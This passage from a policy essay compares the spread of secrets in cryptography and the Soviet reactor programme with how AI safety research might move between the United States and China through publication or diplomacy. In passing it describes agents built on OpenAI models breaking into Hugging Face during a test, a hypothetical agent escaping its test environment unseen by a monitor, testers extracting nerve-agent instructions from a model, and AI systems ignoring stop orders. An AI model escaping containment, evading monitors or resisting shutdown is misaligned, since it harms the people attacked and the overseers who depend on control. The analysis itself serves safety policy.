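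The United States kept another discovery secret for much longer. IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard, a cipher that the American government adopted for unclassified information in 1977. By 1974 IBM's designers knew about a powerful attack, now called differential cryptanalysis. The National Security Agency knew about it too. Don Coppersmith, one of the designers, explained in 1994 that IBM kept quiet after discussions with the agency, because revealing the attack would have reduced the American advantage over other countries in cryptography. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, who worked in Israel, discovered the attack independently and published it in 1990.

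The attack compares pairs of messages. Many ciphers mix a message *a* with a secret key *k* by an operation written ⊕, which compares two strings of bits and records where they differ. If the attacker encrypts a second message *b* with the same key, the key cancels out:

(*a* ⊕ *k*) ⊕ (*b* ⊕ *k*) = *a* ⊕ *b*

The attacker therefore knows the difference between the two mixed messages without knowing the key. The cipher then scrambles the bits using tables called S-boxes. In a badly designed table, a particular input difference might produce a particular output difference half the time, compared with one time in 16 by chance. The attacker encrypts many pairs and tests guesses for part of the key. The expected pattern stands out when a guess is correct.

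IBM chose the standard's S-boxes to weaken these patterns. The government then published the complete cipher, including the S-boxes, but not the reasons for choosing them. Foreign users could therefore use an American defence against an attack they had never heard of.

Foreign designers couldn't learn what made the tables strong. In 1987 Japanese researchers introduced the FEAL cipher. Biham and Shamir found that they could break its eight-round version with about 2,000 chosen messages, while the full American standard required about 2⁴⁷, or 140 trillion. FEAL had other weaknesses, but its designers probably wouldn't have chosen that structure if they had known about the attack.

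Secrecy also made people suspicious of the standard. The National Security Agency had pressed for a shorter key, which made the cipher easier to break by trying every possible key, and some critics suspected that the agency had also hidden a weakness in the S-boxes. These tables were stronger than random ones, but outsiders couldn't tell whether they had been carefully designed or sabotaged until they understood the attack.

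The table shows how long outsiders took to repeat each discovery.

| Discovery | Known in secret | Published by outsiders | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The idea of public-key cryptography | 1970 | 1976 | 6 years |
| A practical method based on prime numbers | 1973 | 1977 | 4 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis | By 1974 | 1990 | At least 16 years |

These figures partly support both sides of the argument about rediscovery. Outsiders eventually found everything in the table, but the attack stayed secret long enough to give the American government a real advantage. The table omits any discovery that an agency still keeps secret and nobody else has made, so the typical delay may be longer than it suggests.

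The American government chose a much more open process to replace its old standard. In 1997 it invited designs from around the world, and researchers spent several years trying to break the 15 accepted candidates. Two Belgians designed the winner, now called the Advanced Encryption Standard. Users in many countries had good reason to trust the cipher because so many people had tried to break it. It now secures most of the world's financial transactions.

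Openness helped outsiders notice when intelligence agencies tried to weaken other standards, though it did not stop the agencies from trying. In 2007 two Microsoft researchers warned that a random-number generator in an American standard could contain a hidden way to predict its output. They could work this out because the government had published the specification.

### Reactor warnings that went nowhere

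The Soviet nuclear industry had a more basic problem, because some warnings never reached the people who ran its own reactors.

Water cooled the core of Chernobyl's RBMK reactors, but it also absorbed some of the neutrons that kept the nuclear reaction going. Steam absorbs far fewer neutrons, so in some conditions the reaction sped up when more water boiled, which produced more heat and boiled still more water. The effect grew stronger as operators pulled control rods out of the core.

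On 30 November 1975, an accident in the first large RBMK reactor, at the Leningrad plant, released radioactive material. Sheretyuk and Karpukhina, two Ukrainian historians, describe it as the largest accident of its period and a precursor to Chernobyl. Officials blamed a manufacturing defect in a fuel tube. But in 1976 a commission set up by the ministry in charge recommended further work on the emergency shutdown system, which suggests that its members saw a problem with the design. The Kurchatov Institute, a leading Soviet nuclear laboratory, also wanted an additional, faster-acting system.

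*The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), an official reassessment by advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, concludes that Chernobyl's staff did not know the nature and causes of the Leningrad accident, because the organisations that operated the plants did not exchange enough information. A Soviet inquiry reprinted in the same volume goes further, saying that nobody told those in charge of operating RBMK plants the real causes.

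This ignorance mattered at Chernobyl in April 1986. The rules required operators to keep the equivalent of at least 15 control rods in the core. Chernobyl's operators thought this was to keep power evenly distributed, and apparently didn't know that the reactor could become violently unstable with fewer rods. The Leningrad plant had also been running well below 15 rods before its accident. A full explanation of that accident would have given Chernobyl's operators a good reason to stop their test.

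But secrecy was only part of the Soviet case. In 1983, engineers starting up new reactors at Ignalina in Lithuania and at Chernobyl discovered a flaw in the control rods. Each rod had a section of graphite below the part that absorbed neutrons. When a fully raised rod came down, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core and could briefly speed up the reaction there. The emergency shutdown system could therefore increase the reactor's power before reducing it, and the rods took 18 seconds to go all the way in.

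The chief designer told the other RBMK plants about the flaw in the control rods and promised to correct it. But he didn't change the rods, and the plants never adopted the operating limits he proposed. According to the IAEA's advisers, people widely believed that the dangerous conditions would never arise, and the matter was apparently forgotten. Three years later the flaw probably helped to destroy the Chernobyl reactor, though the advisers say nobody can be certain of the final cause.

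After the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, the American nuclear industry improved operator training and the way it learned from earlier problems. These lessons were public, but the IAEA found that the Soviet Union had not acted on them either. Soviet plants lacked an independent regulator with the power to resist pressure for more electricity and shut down a reactor, which publication can't replace.

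Less than a month and a half after the disaster, the Soviet authorities announced that every RBMK would get additional neutron absorbers, and that operators would have to keep the equivalent of 30 rods in the core instead of 15. The Soviet inquiry took the speed of this response as evidence that the designers had understood the dangers and known how to reduce them.

Working from partial data, foreign analysts helped expose a flaw in Chernobyl's control rods. At a meeting in Vienna in August 1986, Soviet experts blamed the operators and did not mention the flaw, but they did provide data on the state of the reactor just before the accident. When some foreign analysts used these data in their own models, they had trouble reproducing the power surge, so they looked for an additional cause. Western analysts were apparently the first to suggest publicly that the rods had made the accident worse,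 and Soviet experts acknowledged the effect in 1987.

### Which case alignment research resembles

Much published alignment research, like public-key cryptography, can be written down as mathematics and code. DeepSeek took up constitutional AI, and Fudan University took up sparse autoencoders, without exchanges like those between weapons laboratories. But methods spread less easily than these cases suggest, because both groups were very capable and a team that failed to reproduce an American method would probably not have written a paper about it.

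Open weights make the transfer easier than anything in the nuclear cases. The United States never gave Soviet engineers a warhead to practise fitting locks on, but a developer in Shanghai can download Google DeepMind's Gemma 3 and the interpretability tools made for it, and repeat a published experiment on exactly the same model. If her results differ, she knows she has made a mistake and can correct it before trying the method on her own company's model. She needs less help from the inventors and doesn't have to take their word that the method works. She still needs some trust, because a malicious developer could hide harmful behaviour in a model's weights that is very hard to find.

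Other alignment methods are more like the complex modern nuclear locks, because the owner is most reluctant to reveal the details that a recipient most needs. Suppose a company makes its model more honest by removing some documents from the early training data, adding specially written ones later, and then rewarding honest answers. It has adjusted each step to suit the others. A foreign developer who copied only the reward might get little benefit, but a full explanation would reveal much of how the company builds its models.

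In one small example, DeepSeek published how briefly it used preference scores in training R1, but the same number of steps might be too many or too few for a different model with different data. The people who ran the training probably know which warning signs to look for, but they could describe only some of these in a paper and would notice others only while watching a run.

RAND's advice to favour non-technical subjects in talks with China makes most sense for methods of this kind. It is less persuasive for a sparse autoencoder trained on a public model, because a written description and some code give recipients most of what they need without revealing anything about a private system.

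A safeguard that developers can share easily may also be easy to remove. A separate program that checks a chatbot's answers for bomb-making instructions resembles an early nuclear lock, since a developer can attach it to almost any model. But anyone who downloads an open-weight model can leave the program out. Filtering the training data is harder to undo, but it changes the training itself, so a developer can't add it to a finished model. The comparison isn't exact, because constitutional AI also changes a model's training and still spread easily. How easily a safeguard spreads seems to depend on whether someone can follow the procedure without knowing the rest of the publisher's training process.

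Research on how to defeat AI safeguards resembles differential cryptanalysis in that keeping an attack secret gives its discoverer an advantage but leaves other designers to repeat avoidable mistakes. Publishing attacks is probably less safe for AI, however, than the example of cryptography suggests. Once researchers understood differential cryptanalysis, they could calculate how well a new cipher would resist it. Nobody can yet calculate how well a language model will resist every attempt to get around its training, so publishing an attack may not lead to a reliable defence.

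Delays would also matter more in AI, where methods go out of date quickly. Four years was a fairly short wait for a new cipher, because people use a good one for decades.

Among alignment publications, reports of failures most resemble the reactor warnings. A developer can report that a monitor stops detecting deception after a certain kind of training without sharing a laboratory or revealing much about how to build a stronger model. But the report may embarrass the developer and any government that owns it. The Soviet ministry that investigated the Leningrad accident belonged to the same state that had approved the reactor and needed its electricity. A state-owned AI laboratory would need an independent body that could publish such warnings even if the laboratory's managers objected, and foreign developers would need people with enough authority to act on them.

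## Whether diplomacy could carry the same knowledge

A company that publishes a safety method can't choose its readers, make them use the method, or require anything in return, but governments can do all three, at least in principle.

Suppose American testers find a new way to get instructions for a nerve agent out of a popular open-weight model. Posting the method online would be reckless, because nobody can fix the copies that people have already downloaded. But an American official could describe it privately to a Chinese counterpart and ask for a comparable Chinese finding in exchange. If the Chinese government took the danger seriously, it could order every developer in the country, including companies whose engineers never read American papers, to test for the problem before releasing another model.

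Diplomacy's most important advantage over publication is probably that governments can give orders. The published methods that Chinese developers have reported borrowing mostly improve their products as well as making them safer. If a company adopts a safeguard that only costs money, it falls behind its competitors, but a regulator can require every company to adopt it. Unlike publication, diplomacy also lets two governments each promise to hold back a dangerous model if the other does the same.

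Allies have shown that governments can do sensitive technical work together through official channels, though rivals have done much less of it. In late 2024, the American and British AI safety institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before the companies released them. The institutes published much of what they found but could withhold dangerous details.

### Geneva and the safety institutes

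American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to hold them. American officials said beforehand that they weren't seeking technical collaboration and that their export controls were not up for negotiation. Afterwards, the American government said it had raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese government said it had complained about American restrictions. The two governments issued no joint statement and held no second round before Biden left office.

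The Geneva meeting was a poor test of whether diplomats could pass on alignment research, because the United States had ruled out technical collaboration. But it shows how little a government may be willing to offer a rival. Four days earlier, the British institute had released its Inspect testing platform to the public. A Chinese engineer who downloaded it would have got more practical help with testing models than the two delegations are known to have given each other.

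Friendlier governments have gone further. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members were nine countries and the European Union, but not China. In 2025 the network tested how well the safeguards of two open-weight models worked in ten languages, including Mandarin and Cantonese. Its members translated thousands of prompts and published the results, so developers in Beijing could learn from a test in their own language, even though their government had no part in it. But the developers could not ask the testers which prompts had been hard to translate, or see anything the testers chose to leave out.

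China had no single institute to represent it when the network formed. In February 2025, alongside an international AI summit in Paris, Chinese institutions presented the China AI Safety and Development Association as their counterpart to the foreign institutes. The association brings together existing bodies such as Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Laboratory. At its launch, it served more to represent them abroad than to run tests with its own staff.

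That gives foreigners someone to talk to, but the arrangement is awkward for exchanging secrets. Shanghai AI Laboratory develops its own models, so an American agency that gave the association a sensitive test might also be giving it to a developer. A separate government institute with its own testers would be easier to trust. The American and British institutes are set up this way, though both belong to governments that want their own AI industries to succeed.

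In July 2026 China launched a wider grouping of its own, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, with 29 countries and no major Western democracy, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). Pakistan, a founding member, warned the UN Security Council that safety measures must not become a way to deny countries technology. Many governments now belong to one grouping or the other, and an official exchange between the United States and China would have to take place outside both.

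### The dialogue agreed in September 2026

The United States and China officially discussed AI again on 20 September 2026, at trade talks in New York. Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the delegations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry described this as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism. Some reports called it simply the first AI dialogue, overlooking the earlier talks in Geneva.

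Bessent said the United States had proposed that it and China notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security. Later that week, Trump and Xi agreed in Washington to set up a channel for such incidents and a continuing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) found it unclear which incidents would qualify and what each side would tell the other.

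Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy interviewed by VOA, thinks that before the channel could operate, both governments would have to make their big AI companies report serious incidents at home. They would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one country tells the other, and probably hire technical staff to run the system. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expects the channel to cover serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

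The recipient of an incident notice could learn something about alignment from it, depending on what it contained. If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese port's computers during a test, a notice giving the time, the target and an assurance that nobody ordered the attack might prevent a crisis. Chinese developers would learn more from an explanation of how the agent escaped its test environment and why the company's monitor missed it. But that explanation would also reveal weaknesses in an American system, so the sender would have a strong reason to leave it out. Incident notices would probably be better at preventing misunderstandings than at spreading safety methods.

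Developers can sometimes publish that kind of explanation themselves. In July 2026 hundreds of agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI published a technical report on the attack in August, a month before Trump and Xi agreed to set up their channel. But the channel is meant to reassure a government while it is under attack, and a public report written weeks later can't do that.

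Putting the dialogue inside the trade talks gave it powerful sponsors, but it also tied AI safety to tariffs and computer chips. It wasn't obvious who was responsible for the dialogue, even to people who follow Chinese diplomacy. On 8 October a reporter asked China's foreign ministry when the new dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, told him to ask the department in charge, according to *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*, a news item from the Chinese financial outlet 华尔街见闻.

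### What happened in November

Bessent gave the clearest sign that the dialogue might carry technical knowledge. In a speech in New York on 10 November, he said he expected the two sides "to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (reported in The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

An exchange of "best practices" could convey a lot or very little. If American testers explained how they get a model to perform at its best in a cyberattack test, Chinese testers would learn something that public frameworks usually leave out. Exchanging documents that were already online would add no new knowledge, but it might still do some good, because a company is more likely to read a framework sent by a minister than one published among hundreds of papers in the same week.

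A new dispute over chips also threatened the dialogue. On 16 November the Trump administration tightened restrictions on Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in overseas data centres, and China threatened countermeasures the next day. Trump and Xi still met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that it remained unclear what the incident channel would cover and how it would work.

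In Shenzhen, Xi called for closer communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and to keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, as Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) summarised the contrast. He opposed "any form of globalist regulation", though he also said "we have to watch it", in remarks quoted in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. (SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI.)

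Trump's and Xi's positions may be closer than they sound. Trump objected to international rules, but two governments can compare test methods without any. The next day he announced that he and Xi had agreed to create "joint guardrails", but did not say what they would contain or when negotiations would start, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Xi sounded more enthusiastic about cooperation, but he did not commit China to sharing any test results.

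Bessent also said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. No written statement from the talks included this agreement, according to VOA. Neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance, TechRadar noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The agreement may still be valuable if both armies follow it, but it is a promise of restraint, so it contains nothing an engineer could use to keep an AI system under control.

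It is uncertain whether the exchange Bessent expected took place. A Taiwanese report, 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, gave 27 November as the date of the next dialogue and described meetings to settle the agenda and participants, but named no source for the date. No public account appears to confirm that the dialogue took place that day, or to mention any test method, result or software that one government gave the other that month.

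This silence is only weak evidence that the governments shared nothing, because they would probably keep an exchange of sensitive results secret. But it means that nobody outside the two governments can tell whether the dialogue has made any model safer. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship allows.

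### The same knowledge by two routes

How well diplomacy could replace publication depends on the kind of safety knowledge being shared. The table gives the author's judgement for four kinds, assuming that the two governments already have a working channel, which would take months or years to set up.

| Item | Route | Speed | Who receives it | Can anyone check its use? | If relations break down |
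|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training method | Publication | Days to post, months to reproduce | Anyone | Mostly from developers' own reports | Readers keep the paper |
| | Diplomacy | Months | Chosen agencies and companies | Only with access to training records | Advice stops |
| Interpretability tool | Publication | Hours to download, longer to refit | Anyone | Mostly from developers' own reports | Downloaded copies still work |
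| | Diplomacy | Months | Approved laboratories | Yes, during joint work | Support and updates stop |
| Safety framework | Publication | Hours to read, months to carry out | Anyone | Partly, from test reports and delayed releases | The text stays available |
| | Diplomacy | Months to agree, longer to enforce | Regulators | Yes, by regulators at home | Domestic rules may survive |
| Sensitive test result | Publication | Fast, but often without the details | Anyone, including attackers | By retesting models that outsiders can use | Nobody can recall it |
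| | Diplomacy | Hours or days | A few officials and testers | By retesting models that outsiders can use | Warnings may stop |

Publication is clearly better than diplomacy for sharing training methods and interpretability tools. American companies invent most of these methods, so an American official would first have to get the details from a company, and a Chinese official would then have to find the right engineers. DeepSeek used constitutional AI and the Qwen team built its autoencoders without such help. An official exchange would be more useful for methods that are hard to write down, but companies are most reluctant to explain those.

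Publication can also help in an emergency, when there is no time to ask for permission. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the UN Security Council that his team tried to defend itself against the July attack with closed American models, but the models' safeguards blocked the team. It used an open-source Chinese model instead, as Roytburg recounts. Releasing a model goes much further than publishing a safety paper, and attackers could have used the model too. Still, the case shows how quickly openly released work can reach people its developer never considered.

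Safety frameworks benefit from both publication and diplomacy. A company can get the text from a website, but until a regulator insists, it may ignore the part about delaying a release. In an invented example, twenty Chinese developers could use a safeguard, and the five biggest build the most dangerous models. If the method is public, each developer has a 30% chance of adopting it. Talks have a 40% chance of success, and if they succeed, the Chinese government makes the five biggest use it.

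| Route | Expected adopters among the five | Expected adopters among the other 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Publication only | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Diplomacy only | 2.0 | 0 |
| Both | 2.9 | 4.5 |

Diplomacy protects the world better here if only the five biggest developers could cause a catastrophe, and publication does if any of the 20 could. Using both works best in either case, unless publication makes the talks less likely to succeed, which it might if the safeguard was the only thing the Americans had to trade.

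Diplomacy is better than publication for sharing sensitive test results, but the recipient could misuse them. A security service that learned how to get around a model's safeguards could use the method instead of telling its country's developers, much as American officials kept a powerful attack on ciphers secret. The sender could reduce this risk by leaving out the prompts and giving only a warning, such as the kind of weapon that Chinese testers should check for. The recipients would then have to find the weakness themselves, which might take good testers a week and be impossible for poor ones.

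Both sides would also have trouble knowing whether the exchange was fair. If the United States hands over five findings and China hands over two, China may be holding back, or it may have only two. Open publication avoids this problem because those who publish don't expect anything in return.

People keep the papers they already have when governments quarrel, but a government angry enough to end talks might also restrict new papers. Talks in one area can continue while relations worsen in another, as they did after the new chip controls in November, though the trade truce between the countries was due to expire on 10 January 2027.

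### Expert talks and the Singapore Consensus

Track II talks are unofficial meetings of experts from rival countries who have no authority to negotiate for their governments. These experts can speak more freely than diplomats and usually know more about the technology.

In one series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, senior Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing in March 2024. Participants including Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian AI pioneer, and Andrew Yao, a leading Chinese computer scientist, endorsed a list of red lines, such as that no AI system should help people make weapons of mass destruction, or copy or improve itself without human approval. Shanghai AI Laboratory later built its framework around red lines too, but the term was already common, so this doesn't prove a connection. The meeting did at least show that prominent Chinese and Western scientists could endorse the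 same list.

Everyone who wasn't in Beijing received that list as a published statement. The participants could also ask each other what a term meant, which experiments had failed, or whom to call about a problem. This kind of contact helped American and Russian weapons scientists build the trust they needed for more sensitive work.

Track II talks also depend partly on publication, because American export controls generally do not cover published research. If American companies published less, their researchers could safely discuss less with Chinese colleagues, in private as well as in public.

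The experts' main weakness is that they can't commit anyone to what they agree on. A scientist who agrees in Beijing that no model should cross a red line may go home to a company that disagrees. Official sponsors can help get the message to people with authority, but they may also make the experts more cautious.

The 2025 Singapore Consensus combined expert talks with publication. It came out of a conference Singapore hosted in April, which included researchers from American and Chinese institutions. It sorts research problems into three areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release. This list can help a funder in Shanghai and a laboratory in San Francisco choose work useful to both, but a reader can't build a monitor from it.

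The Singapore Consensus's idea of "areas of mutual interest" could help officials who don't know which safety research they can discuss without helping a rival. They could start with subjects that competing companies already consider safe to share. Singapore was also well placed to bring people together, because it belongs to the network of safety institutes and can host Chinese researchers. But the Consensus probably did more to organise public research than to move private knowledge between countries, since participants endorsed priorities and didn't have to share unpublished results.

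### Shared terms without shared models

Liu Chong works at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank linked to China's Ministry of State Security. He has proposed that the two countries agree on shared terms for AI risks without sharing their models' parameters. The proposal isn't government policy, but its source is notable because people close to the security services are the ones most likely to object to technical exchanges.

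Shared definitions would solve a problem for the incident channel. In *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, an AFP report in The Straits Times, the investor Stephen Wu commented on the September agreement and asked whether an "incident" meant a stolen model, an AI-assisted intrusion or a market crash. Translation adds to the difficulty because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. An American who proposes talks on AI *anquan* may be thinking of models that deceive their users, while a Chinese official may also be thinking of politically unwelcome answers, which Chinese regulators treat as a security risk.

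Suppose both governments define "loss of control" as a case in which an AI system keeps acting for more than a minute after an authorised person orders it to stop. An American official could then report three such cases in a month without revealing anything about the model. Her Chinese counterpart would know what she meant and could count cases at home in the same way.

Shared definitions are less useful when they depend on test results. The countries might agree to call a model "high risk" if it completes half of a set of realistic cyberattacks. If American testers use easy tasks and Chinese testers use hard ones, the same model might score 60% in the United States and 30% in China, and the shared term would hide the difference in standards. To make the scores comparable, testers would have to share at least some tasks. They could do this without exchanging parameters, which would be compatible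 with Liu's condition, but it would require more trust than agreeing on a glossary.

Defenders of publication can argue that diplomacy needs a technical vocabulary, and that open research created it. Some evidence supports this. Chinese government frameworks discuss loss of control and self-replicating AI, and developers on both sides describe dangerous capabilities, thresholds and safeguards in similar ways. Negotiators who want to compare tests don't have to invent these concepts. Published research also lets each government's advisers check whether a proposed definition makes sense before responding to the other side.

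But diplomats can manage without much of this vocabulary. Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, which required no knowledge of alignment research. In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to set up a dialogue, although they hadn't clearly agreed on a name for the technology. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", while the Chinese foreign ministry used "AI" in its account of the same meeting.

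Governments can also write technical definitions themselves. American and Soviet negotiators did so at length in their nuclear weapons treaties, because each side worried that the other would exploit a vague word. Published terms may not mean the same thing to everyone who uses them. Track II participants from Brookings and Tsinghua University have worked on a glossary of AI terms, which suggests that reading each other's papers was not enough.

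The claim that diplomacy depends on published research is therefore convincing for agreements about tests and thresholds, but much less so for hotlines and simple promises of restraint. The dependence would also grow if American laboratories stopped publishing. Negotiators could still use terms like "loss of control", but a laboratory might discover a new kind of failure, and Chinese officials could hardly ask for a test of it if they had never heard of it.
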